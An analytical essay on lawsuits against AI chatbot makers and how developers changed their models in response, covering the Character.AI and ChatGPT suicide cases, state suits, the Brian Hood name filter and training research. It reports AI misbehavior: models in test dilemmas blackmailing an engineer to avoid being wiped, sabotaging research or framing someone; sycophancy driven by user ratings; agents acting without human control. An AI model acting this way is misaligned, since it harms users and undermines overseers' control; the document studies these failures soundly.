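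Under the square root rule, Waymo's 11 claims would get a weight of about 0.1, and an insurer that applied the rule mechanically would charge Waymo nearly the same premium as for human drivers. The rule measures how precisely an insurer can estimate a company's accident rate from its claims. Showing that the rate is far below average takes much less evidence, provided the insurer knows how many miles the cars drove and how often human drivers crash. Nobody has comparable figures for health advice, such as how often people come to harm after asking a pharmacist, a relative or a search engine about ibuprofen.

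Even this comparison doesn't show Waymo's engineers which maneuver to improve. It also gets harder to repeat as the cars get safer. At the current rate of 11 claims per 25.3 million miles, Waymo would have to drive about 108 million miles with each of two software versions to have an 80% chance of detecting that the new one had halved the claim rate. Its engineers don't need to wait that long, because the cars' sensors record what happened in every crash.

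Weil, Pistillo and colleagues expect liability for crashes to move from drivers to manufacturers as more cars drive themselves. They think manufacturers will find it easier than drivers to go without insurance. If they do, the company that controls the driving software will pay for its crashes directly, instead of paying a premium based on the average losses of a group.

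## What AI lawsuits have asked for and what developers changed

Families, states and advocacy groups have sued AI developers often enough that we can compare what the plaintiffs asked for with what the companies did. Character.AI and OpenAI both changed their chatbots without a court order after parents blamed them for a child's death, and both announced safety measures on the day the parents sued. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have held a chatbot maker liable for a death or physical injury, so these cases mainly show how developers respond to public accusations and the prospect of more lawsuits.

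### The Character.AI case

Character.AI is an app for chatting with fictional characters. Sewell Setzer, a boy in Florida, started using it in April 2023, shortly after turning 14, and became attached to a chatbot modeled on a character from *Game of Thrones*. He killed himself on February 28, 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google on October 22, 2024 (Law360, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*). She argued that the app's design was unreasonably dangerous for children and that the company had been careless in offering it to them.

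On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway let all but one of the claims go forward, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* (2025). At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether the law would give her a remedy. The ruling therefore didn't establish that the app caused the boy's death.

Conway also kept Google in the case. The company's founders had worked on the underlying technology at Google, which had also provided the company with cloud computing. Google replied that it had never designed or managed the app. Garcia's lawyer compared Google to a manufacturer of component parts, and the model's developer in the warfarin case is in roughly the same position.

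Garcia and the defendants settled before trial. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed the case on January 7, 2026, and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the agreement or reopen the case. Duffy reported for CNN that, according to court documents, the defendants had also settled four other suits in New York, Colorado and Texas. Garcia's case had lasted 442 days. That is quick for a malpractice claim, but chatbot makers typically release several new models in that time.

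### Defects in the app and words in the chat

The most important part of Conway's ruling was about whether Character.AI is a product. American courts generally don't treat ideas as products, so a mother whose son is stabbed by someone imitating a video game can't usually claim that the game was defective. But some courts have treated the software that delivers the ideas as a product. Conway let Garcia's product liability claims proceed as far as they concerned defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app".

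Garcia had complained that the app didn't check users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and had characters imitate human mannerisms. She had also complained about what the characters said to her son about sex and suicide. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations had been possible only because of the alleged design defects.

Lawyers who want a claim to survive will therefore look for a missing feature. In the warfarin case, they could describe the same failure as a dangerous answer from the chatbot or as the app's lack of a list of the medicines a user has mentioned. The second description fits Conway's ruling better and comes closer to describing a fix. A product team could build the list within weeks. The people who train the model would learn less from it, since the model might still fail to use the list.

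The line is hard to apply to behavior that comes from training. Somebody designed the characters to stutter and say "uhm", but users encounter this only as words. In an article on the case, AEI, a Washington think tank, argues that the case is about whether a chatbot's words caused harm, however Garcia's lawyers describe it, and that the First Amendment protects those words as it protects video games. Conway said she wasn't prepared at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech.

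Developers couldn't safely conclude from the ruling that only features matter. Conway made that distinction for the product liability claims, while Garcia's negligence claim made the broader argument that releasing the app created a foreseeable risk. The ruling also doesn't bind other judges, and no appeals court will review it because the case settled. Soon after the decision, the law professor Eric Goldman warned in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early wins like this one might give plaintiffs false hope, though he also raised the opposite possibility, that such suits extinguish the AI industry.

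### The coordinated cases over ChatGPT

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, killed himself on April 11, 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI on August 26, alleging that its moderation system had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm and that nobody had intervened. OpenAI denies responsibility and says ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

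If the parents' figure is right, OpenAI already had the most useful information in its logs while he was alive. Its software could detect that something was wrong, but the company lacked a good plan for what to do next. A lawsuit could at least make that omission hard to ignore.

Seven more people or families sued in November 2025, and their lawyers asked California's courts to put all eight cases before one judge. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), dated February 3, granted the request and added four newer cases, making 12. The 12 are officially called the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases, or JCCP 5431. Five of the original eight concern deaths, including those of two minors. In one of the newer cases, a bank is suing on behalf of the estate of a woman killed by her son.

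The original eight all involve GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT for much of 2024 and 2025. In their request to the court, the lawyers attacked five of OpenAI's choices:

- a memory that stored intimate details about the user
- human mannerisms meant to convey empathy
- sycophancy, the habit of flattering users and agreeing with them
- a tendency to keep conversations going
- constant availability, which let the chatbot take the place of other people.

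They also said that OpenAI had tested the model too little and failed to warn users. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* points out that a motion like this argues one side's case.

This list would help a developer much more than a bill for damages. OpenAI could switch off memory for some users in a day, while sycophancy comes from training and takes longer to fix. Constant availability is one reason people find chatbots useful. But every plaintiff used a product with all five features, so the cases can't show which one did the harm or how much it did. OpenAI could find out more by giving groups of users different versions and comparing their conversations.

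The chat logs are even more specific, but specific facts don't always show what to fix. Mathias Habib was a 15-year-old in Lebanon whose family sued in October 2026. His father told KQED that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's sessions with ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had led Mathias to believe that a person of his character was bound to suffer. These details help explain how a conversation went wrong, but OpenAI can't fix the problem by banning the word "flourishing".

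The cases have moved slowly. In August 2026 Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). The Habibs and three other plaintiffs sued on October 14, and their lawyers expected those cases to join the group. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) reported on December 1 that the families were still waiting to learn whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible. Nearly 20 months after Adam Raine's death, no jury had reached a verdict in any of these cases.

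OpenAI had already removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, though it initially kept the model available to software developers. Any verdict on GPT-4o's sycophancy will therefore concern a model that ChatGPT's users can no longer choose. A verdict on memory or human mannerisms could still be useful, because later versions of ChatGPT also have them.

### What the states want

On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) describes a complaint alleging that ChatGPT contributed to mass shootings and drove users to suicide. Florida also wants to hold the chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. More than 20 other suits were pending against the company at the time. Kentucky had sued Character.AI in January.

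Eight more states sued OpenAI on October 14: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. The states share the same lawyers, and large parts of their complaints are identical, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). They mainly accuse OpenAI of calling its products safe when they weren't. Their examples include products encouraging violence and delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice, and AI agents committing computer crimes. The states also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent. Iowa added a separate claim about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents.

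An accusation this broad gives engineers little idea of what to change first. If the offense is promising more safety than the product provides, OpenAI can fix the product or promise less. A company that stopped calling its chatbot "trustworthy" could weaken the next claim of this kind without preventing any injuries. The claims about children are more useful because the states point to specifics such as the app's 12+ and 13+ age ratings.

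Nine state courts may now consider similar claims against OpenAI. If they disagree about what the company should have done, it will face the conflicting standards that van der Merwe and colleagues worried about.

Private plaintiffs are also testing whether a developer must protect people who never used its chatbot. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* describes a suit in which a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI answered that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. If a court rejected this defense, it would have to say, at least roughly, what a developer should do when a user seems dangerous.

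### What changed, and how soon

The OpenAI rows in this table count from Adam Raine's death and his parents' suit, except for the last one.

| Allegation | What the developer changed | Date | Days since the harm | Days since the suit or complaint | Days since a ruling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Character.AI's chatbots talked to a child about sex and suicide | Guardrails for children and suicide prevention resources | October 22, 2024 | 237 | 0 | No ruling yet |
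| Character.AI didn't check ages or protect minors | Announced an end to open-ended chat for under-18s | October 29, 2025 | 609 | 372 | 161 |
| ChatGPT gave parents no control | Parental controls, with alerts when a teenager seems to be in acute distress | September 29, 2025 | 171 | 34 | No ruling yet |
| ChatGPT responded badly to a suicidal user | Retrained the default model to respond better to distress | October 3, 2025 | 175 | 38 | No ruling yet |
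| GPT-4o was sycophantic and fostered dependence | Removed it from ChatGPT | February 13, 2026 | 308 | 171 | No ruling yet |
| ChatGPT said an Australian mayor had gone to prison for bribery | Blocked his name | By December 2024 | Unknown | Unknown, but under 21 months | No ruling |

Most of these changes came within a few months of the suit, far sooner than Whitford's manufacturers received verdicts. All but one of the changes came before any judge had ruled in the case, and every change in the Character.AI and Raine cases came before a settlement or judgment had set compensation for the harm.

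Only the last two changes prompted by the Raine case affected which model users talked to or how it behaved. The other four added features, blocked names or barred users. That pattern fits a ruling that directs lawyers toward features, but a company in a hurry would also make changes like these.

Ending open-ended chat for minors was the bluntest of these measures and may have been the most effective at keeping teenagers away from harmful characters, but it also took that feature away from teenagers who weren't being harmed. Garcia was skeptical of the change, and Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* reports that advocates and people suing the company doubted the limits would be enough. The company hasn't shown that fewer teenagers came to harm.

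### How a precise complaint led to a crude fix

Brian Hood, the Australian mayor in the table, had reported a bribery scandal. ChatGPT generated false claims that he had gone to prison for taking part in it. In March 2023 his lawyers gave OpenAI 28 days to correct the error or face a defamation suit, which would have been one of the first over a chatbot's output. He never went through with the suit.

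In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped with an error message whenever it was about to write "Brian Hood". It did the same for a few other names, including Jonathan Turley, an American law professor. ChatGPT had falsely claimed that Turley had been accused of sexual harassment.

Hood's complaint was very specific, identifying both the false statement and the truth. But the filter removed every sentence that named him, including the true one that he had exposed the scandal. It also affected everyone who shared his name. Anyone could stop ChatGPT from reading a web page by putting one of the blocked names on it. The filter also blocked "David Mayer", which OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged by mistake.

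The model could still falsely attribute crimes to other people. Training it to be accurate about people in general is hard, while a filter quickly removes the risk that the complainant will sue. OpenAI had addressed that risk more than the underlying fault. Medical researchers would call this defensive practice.

A judgment in another case gave developers little reason to do more. Mark Walters, an American radio host, sued OpenAI in June 2023 after ChatGPT generated text for a journalist saying that he had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because OpenAI warned users that ChatGPT could make mistakes, the journalist hadn't believed the claim, and Walters hadn't shown that OpenAI was negligent. Developers could learn from the ruling that warnings help in court, but not how accurate their models have to be.

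### Whether the lawsuits caused the changes

The dates suggest that lawsuits led to safer products, but other pressures were growing at the same time. Character.AI had the guardrails ready on the day Garcia sued, according to Value The Markets' *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments*, so it must have begun work on them earlier. It may have expected the suit or planned the guardrails regardless.

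Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors has even more possible causes. On September 11, 2025, the Federal Trade Commission demanded information about child safety from seven companies with chatbots, including Character.AI and OpenAI. Five days later, a Senate subcommittee heard from parents. California's governor signed a law on companion chatbots on October 13. On October 28, two senators introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors, and Character.AI announced its own ban the next day. The company cited news reports and questions from regulators.

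These pressures were connected to the lawsuits, though. In testimony published by the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025), one of the parents introduced herself as the second person in the country to bring a product liability suit against an AI company. A commentator quoted by Bloomberg Government said that the litigation had generated the government probes and public outcry. Goldberg and Zipursky argued that lawsuits, press and regulators reinforce one another, and they did so here, so the lawsuits deserve some of the credit along with the Senate hearing.

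Developers have also made similar changes when nobody had sued over the behavior. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. Users complained, and the company started withdrawing it within three days. It then traced the problem partly to a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, a much more precise diagnosis than any of the lawsuits has produced. In August 2025 Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children. About two weeks later Meta said it was training them not to discuss romance or self-harm with teenagers. The report and the politicians' reaction to it were clearly the immediate cause, though Meta also had reason to worry because it was already facing many lawsuits over its social media apps.

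The removal of GPT-4o is a particularly weak example of lawsuits changing what a developer does. OpenAI first removed the model from ChatGPT on August 7, 2025, when it released GPT-5. This was 19 days before the Raines sued. OpenAI then restored the model for paying customers who missed it. When it finally removed GPT-4o, it said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day.

The evidence that a lawsuit prompted a change is stronger for parental controls. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI said it had planned to describe its work on users in crisis after its next major update but was doing so sooner because of recent cases. It also admitted that the model's safety training could weaken in long conversations. The suit seems to have prompted OpenAI to admit this publicly, where other developers could read it, though the company can't have learned of the weakness from a complaint it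 had just received. A week later, OpenAI promised parental controls within a month.

Most plausibly, the lawsuits made developers act sooner on problems they already knew something about. John Graham concluded something similar about carmakers. There is much less evidence that the courts' rulings influenced developers. Character.AI made its biggest change five months after Conway's decision but only six weeks after the Senate hearing. No court had awarded damages, so they can't have had a direct effect, though fear of paying them may have influenced developers.

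### What confidential settlements hide

Legal Newsline reports that the parties in Garcia's case released few details of their settlement. Outsiders don't know how much the defendants paid, whether they promised any changes, or what evidence the lawyers had obtained. The complaint and Conway's ruling remain public, but the complaint is an accusation, and the ruling decided only that most of the claims could proceed.

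This secrecy hurt Character.AI's competitors but not Character.AI, which knew what was in its own files. OpenAI had to defend similar claims without knowing what Character.AI's staff had discovered about teenagers who grow attached to a chatbot. An insurer pricing such claims would have had no figure to start from. The families and the company issued a joint statement that praised the company's "innovative and decisive steps" on teen safety and encouraged other companies to adopt similar standards. Other companies can copy only the changes they can see, such as the age limit, so if Character.AI found a better way to train its models, they would have to work it out themselves.

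A settlement can also come just before the evidence would have become public. In November 2026, Snap settled with two young people's families or representatives during jury selection, ending a bellwether trial over harm to children from social media, according to Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*. Lawyers use bellwether trials to learn how juries react to typical cases. Had the trial gone ahead, witnesses would have testified in open court and lawyers would have shown the jury internal documents.

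Families have good reasons to settle privately, since they get money sooner and few parents want strangers reading their child's last conversations. Lawyers could protect that privacy and still share the technical facts by removing identifying details, as the anesthesiologists did with thousands of claims before studying them. Nobody seems to have set up a similar system for AI lawsuits.

### When a court order specifies the repair

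Besides money, plaintiffs can ask for an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it. The Raines asked for one requiring OpenAI to check users' ages, give parents controls, end conversations about methods of self-harm and submit to quarterly audits by an independent monitor. OpenAI introduced parental controls within five weeks of the filing, without a court order. It didn't adopt a general rule of ending conversations about self-harm methods. Such a rule could leave a suicidal person with nobody to talk to.

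An injunction is usually more specific than an award of damages because, in American federal courts, the judge issuing it must describe in reasonable detail what the defendant has to do.

Companies often agree to specific product changes in a settlement, and when a government is the plaintiff the terms are usually public. In 2022 the Federal Trade Commission accused Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, of letting strangers talk to children by default. Epic agreed to keep voice and text chat off for children and teenagers unless a teenager, or a younger child's parent, turned it on. That term is precise enough for an engineer to carry out without knowing anything about the case.

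Meta's August 2026 settlement with the state attorneys general is the most relevant example for chatbots. The states had accused Meta of designing its social media apps to keep young people hooked and of collecting children's data without proper consent. Meta agreed to new safeguards. Other companies can read those commitments and get some idea of what the states will accept, which they couldn't do with Garcia's settlement. Bernard and Hendrix note that many of the states' claims against OpenAI resemble the ones Meta had just resolved, so OpenAI has good reason to study the deal.

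Still, commitments like these come out of bargaining. Meta and the states had to agree on the safeguards, but nobody had to prove they would reduce harm. A safeguard that works for a video feed may also be useless in a private conversation with a chatbot.

*Meta settlement leaves thousands of youth-harm cases unresolved* (California Courts Newsroom, 2026) reports that the deal doesn't bind families with their own lawsuits against Meta, but that lawyers expect the new safeguards to affect their arguments. The families could argue that the safeguards were feasible all along. American courts generally don't let plaintiffs use a later repair to prove that the original product was defective, because allowing it might discourage companies from making repairs. California's supreme court decided in 1974 that this protection doesn't extend to strict product liability. Many of the cases against OpenAI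 are in California and include strict liability claims, so the plaintiffs may be able to use OpenAI's parental controls as evidence against it. This gives developers a reason to hesitate before fixing a product, though it evidently didn't stop OpenAI from adding the controls.

Some plaintiffs want only an injunction. In November 2026, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under California's unfair competition law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists incidents in which AI agents acted without human control, including a break-in to an Australian government healthcare database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. Suits like this could reach incidents that damages suits miss, because many of these incidents have no injured person with large damages to claim. The law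 will probably require the groups to show that they lost money or property themselves, which is a serious obstacle.

The groups' examples come largely from news reports, which relied partly on the companies' own disclosures, so the developers will learn few new facts from this complaint. The case could give them a legal standard for testing autonomous agents if the groups win and the judge is willing to write one.

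### A defendant that ran out of money

On October 12, 2026, nine months after settling with Garcia, Character.AI filed for bankruptcy. The company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026). It said it would look for a buyer and close the platform if it couldn't find one.

The figures suggest that Character.AI went bankrupt mostly because of its computing costs, rather than lawsuits. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), which relies on 404 Media's account of a declaration by the chief executive, reports that the company spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025. Revenue from all sources never exceeded $5.3 million a month. By August 2026 the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. Legal costs contributed to its troubles, and problems with regulators probably did too, but it would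 have been losing money without any lawsuits.

The bankruptcy also makes it harder to apply whatever the company had learned. To save money, it had stopped developing its own models and started adapting ones others had published. If its engineers had corrected a fault by retraining an old model, they would have had to check for the same fault in the new one. Many employees had also quit because they doubted the company would survive.

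Anyone who still has a claim will now have to compete with other creditors, so a large award would do little to influence Character.AI's managers. A buyer could be easier to influence. The bankruptcy court approved rules for bidding on November 4, according to Character.AI's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Dozens of state attorneys general have told the court that any sale must address child safety, age checks and privacy, and have reserved the right to object. The attorneys general could therefore negotiate specific safeguards with a company that has never been a defendant in these cases. Disney has also agreed to pay $20 million for a permanent license to Character.AI's intellectual property, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). Some of the technology may therefore stay in use after the app has closed and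 the people who knew what had gone wrong with it have left.

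## Whether a specific complaint can be turned into a better-behaved model

Suppose the developer in the warfarin case is solvent, has the whole conversation, and accepts that its chatbot gave a dangerous answer. It would probably need at most a day to stop the chatbot from giving that answer again. Making the model more careful about medicines in general is much harder. Experiments on Anthropic's models suggest that training on close copies of a failure can improve a model's behavior in those situations without fixing the wider problem.

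### Finding the cause

Unlike a hospital or an aircraft maker, an AI developer can run the accident again. Because a model's answers vary, an engineer gives it the conversation up to the question about ibuprofen and generates the next answer 100 times. Suppose 30 of those answers don't mention the warfarin.

The engineer then changes one thing at a time. If the failures stop when the engineer puts a mention of warfarin just before the woman's question, the model can recognize the interaction but fails to use what she said earlier about the medicine. If they continue, it may never have learned that the drugs interact. If they stop when the engineer deletes the health app's instruction to keep answers brief, the app company can solve the problem by rewriting that instruction. Someone with the chat log might tell these causes apart in an afternoon.

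Reruns show what triggers a failure, but not always why. According to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Anthropic's investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Many models write out their reasoning before answering, and engineers can look there for clues. But Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's newest models, is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The record of a conversation may therefore explain less about a failure than it used to, and Lindsey's team increasingly examines activity inside the model instead.

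### From one conversation to a repair

The rerun conversation can be a test that every later version of the model has to pass. That test alone is too narrow, because a model could learn to mention warfarin and still miss other blood thinners. Engineers would therefore write variants with different drugs, wordings and lengths of conversation. They also have to score answers on more than whether they recommend seeing a doctor, since a chatbot that recommends this to everyone would otherwise get a perfect score.

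To turn the conversation into training material, someone writes the answer the chatbot should have given, and engineers adjust the model to make such answers more likely. One example hardly changes a large model, so they would normally generate thousands of similar ones. The model may then learn only that warfarin and ibuprofen don't mix, or it may overgeneralize and start refusing harmless questions about vitamins.

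A filter that looks for the names of the two drugs will miss a user who writes "blood thinner" and "Advil", but a filter wide enough to catch her will also flag a nursing student revising for an exam. The developer can make false alarms less disruptive by sending flagged conversations to a more careful model instead of blocking them. OpenAI began doing that for some users in acute distress in September 2025, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Tightens ChatGPT Weapons Rules for Teens and Adds Violence Safeguards* describes a broader restriction, OpenAI's plan to limit what ChatGPT tells teenagers about weapons and security systems even in chats that seem harmless, so some teenagers with ordinary questions will get worse answers.

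The quickest fix is to give the model a standing instruction to check which medicines the user takes. But a model that stopped accounting for the user's warfarin after 20 messages may also stop following the instruction.

### When feedback makes a model worse

OpenAI's withdrawal of a flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025 illustrates both a fast correction and how training on users' reactions can cause the problem. The company finished releasing the update on a Friday, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). By Sunday, users' reactions and its own monitoring had made the problem clear. That night it changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

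OpenAI trains its models partly by having them write answers, scoring the answers with several rewards, and making high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. A thumbs-down is a specific complaint because it applies to one answer, and OpenAI says it usually means something went wrong. But users also tend to favor answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this reward and several other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward that had kept flattery in check.

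The company's tests hadn't caught this. The update scored well, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery among its launch checks and released the update anyway. The company's published guidelines for its models did have a section against sycophancy, a former OpenAI safety researcher told Fortune (2025). That clear standard was of little use until someone measured whether the model met it. OpenAI afterwards added flattery tests to its launch process.

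The correction was unusually easy because the fault was new and the company could go back to a better version. If every version of a model loses track of medicines, its developer has no better version to restore. Users could also see the flattery, whereas the man with the mole had no reason to click thumbs-down on a reassuring answer.

### What OpenAI's own monitoring picked up

In October 2025, after the Raine lawsuit, OpenAI retrained ChatGPT in a much larger effort to improve behavior that people had complained about. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how staff wrote detailed guides to good and bad responses, checked them with outside experts, retrained the model and measured the results. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners wrote ideal answers, rated the model's answers or advised on the approach.

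| Kind of conversation | Share of users in a week | Fall in poor responses in real use | Acceptable responses on hard tests, before and after | Fall in poor responses compared with GPT-4o, judged by clinicians |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 65% | 27% → 92% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.15% | 65% | 77% → 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 0.15% | about 80% | 50% → 97% | 42% |

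The "before" model in the middle columns is the August version of GPT-5. The 0.15% for suicide is the share of users whose conversations contained explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users by then, so the Australian Psychological Society estimates that this share amounts to 1.2 million people a week.

By comparison, the coordinated lawsuits over ChatGPT will number only 16 even if the four filed in October join them. For each of those cases, some of which aren't about suicide, OpenAI's monitoring detected about 75,000 people with possible suicidal plans in a single week. Most of these people presumably weren't harmed by anything ChatGPT told them, so the figures can't be used to estimate what share of victims sue. But they do show how many relevant conversations a developer can study without waiting to be sued.

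Monitoring can produce many false alarms. If OpenAI's software wrongly flagged one ordinary user in 2,000, those errors would account for 400,000 of the 1.2 million. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false alarms to find enough of the real cases, and that small changes in method can greatly alter its estimates. Reviewers also can't read everything the software finds. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that couldn't keep up with millions of messages. Reading chats also intrudes on users. Cox (2026) reports in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that the chats people review to improve the models can contain sensitive personal information.

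The improvements are probably real, because clinicians who compared answers from different models also preferred the new one. But OpenAI defined what counted as a poor response, and none of the figures measures whether fewer people came to harm. The tests may also exaggerate the progress. Poor responses to signs of psychosis or mania fell by 89% on the test, from 73% to 8%, but by only 65% in real use, though the two figures aren't strictly comparable because the test contains unusually difficult conversations. The clinicians agreed with one another on only 71% to 77% of ratings, so a plaintiff's expert and a careful developer could honestly disagree about whether a given answer was wrong.

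Outside testers were harsher a year later. In October 2026 the advocacy group Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT for Teens and found that it failed in five key areas, according to Bonifacic (2026) in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*. The same week, Chakarian (2026), in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*, covered a report that the chatbot's safeguards had failed in this way. OpenAI had added parent alerts, among other features, soon after the Raines sued.

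### Training on the failure itself

Researchers at Anthropic have tested whether fixing known cases fixes the underlying fault. In 2025 the company found that its Claude models, like those of other developers, sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model with access to company emails learns that the man about to wipe it is having an affair. Some models threatened to expose him.

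*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of training this out of Claude Sonnet 4, measuring how often the model chose blackmail, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. One approach was to generate thousands of similar dilemmas and train the model on transcripts in which an AI behaved properly. Another used examples in which a person, rather than the AI, faced an ethical problem and asked for advice. The AI gave a thoughtful answer in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave. The table gives the size of each training set in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

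| Training examples | Tokens | Misbehavior on the three tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None of these | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves properly | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also reasons about ethics | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Ethical advice to people | 3 million | about 1% |

The most direct fix, training on thousands of examples of the right action in nearly the same situation, removed only about a third of the misbehavior. Examples that included reasons worked far better. Training on examples of advice to people worked as well as training on the largest set of dilemmas, with one twenty-eighth of the text, even though the advice looked nothing like the test. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Without the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution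 more closely, misbehavior rose to 19%.

Kutasov and colleagues also ran a broader automated audit for other kinds of misbehavior. Training on dilemmas similar to the test didn't reduce misbehavior in that audit, while the model trained on advice did better. The same thing happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that Anthropic had trained on such dilemmas. It almost never resorted to blackmail, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had trained with the broader methods.

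Nearly all of Claude's safety training had consisted of ordinary chats, and the misbehavior probably occurred because the model hadn't learned to apply the same values when using tools such as email. No single transcript could have revealed this cause. When the researchers added tool descriptions to ordinary chat examples, misbehavior on the dilemmas fell faster during training, although the model never needed the tools.

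In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude misbehaved much more often when the scenario gave the AI a different name. This matters for products like the health app because companies that build on a model often rename it. A developer that tests a repair only under the model's own name could miss failures that its customers' users will see.

### How far the broader methods reach

Anthropic's researchers also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs. A large set of these reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, and further training didn't undo the gains. But OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that a similar method, training on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AIs, made no substantial difference on realistic tests of chats and agents. The two companies used different documents and models, so both results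 may be right, but a developer can't assume that a method that worked for a competitor will work on its own models.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models trained on identical examples can end up with different values if they were first trained on different written principles. A court or regulator that ordered every developer to train on the same thousand conversations could therefore get different behavior from each developer's model.

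Anthropic has applied its broader methods to every model since Opus 4.5, but those methods haven't solved the problem. In December 2026 Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts.

A developer facing one liability complaint may have good reason to make only a narrow repair, which is cheap and works on conversations like the one in the complaint. It has a financial reason to look for a deeper cause only if it expects to pay for other failures with the same cause. If so, a series of specific complaints may improve safety less than a general incentive to find causes, such as having to pay for all the harm done by its medical advice.

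That argument is plausible, but the experiments support only half of it. They compare training methods but don't test different ways of charging developers for harm, and Anthropic looked for the cause of the blackmail without anyone suing over it. Making harm more expensive overall also did little measurable good in hospitals. And some faults are narrow. Kutasov and colleagues think it makes sense to train directly on a problem such as a particular trick for getting around a model's safeguards. If the chatbot never learned that warfarin and ibuprofen interact, a narrow repair may be all it needs.

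### Many complaints as a test set

Specific complaints become much more useful when a developer collects a varied set of them. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had AI agents search for ways to train away ten known failures, including flattery, deception and made-up claims. For each failure, the agents tried to improve a model's scores on three to five different tests without seeing the test questions. For each test, the researchers calculated how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

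share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

The score is the geometric mean of the shares, which multiplies them together and takes the appropriate root. Suppose a repair to the warfarin chatbot closes 80% of the gap on blood thinners, 80% on sedatives and none on medicines that are unsafe in pregnancy. The ordinary average is 53%, but the geometric mean is zero, so an agent can't get a good score by fixing only the easy cases.

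For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never worked on. The selected methods did better in almost all simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behavior, and they still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. When the agents worked with only one test, the improvement didn't carry over. On deception, Anthropic reports that the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for human researchers, though the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. Most experiments used models far smaller than the leading chatbots.

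This is the best reply to the worry about narrow fixes, because it suggests that they result from too few kinds of cases. It also suggests that repairs are becoming cheap where good tests exist. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, and *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes another agent that retrains models, with little human help, to reduce specific failures such as flattery. People still have to decide what to test, and a case record can help by describing a harm nobody had thought of.

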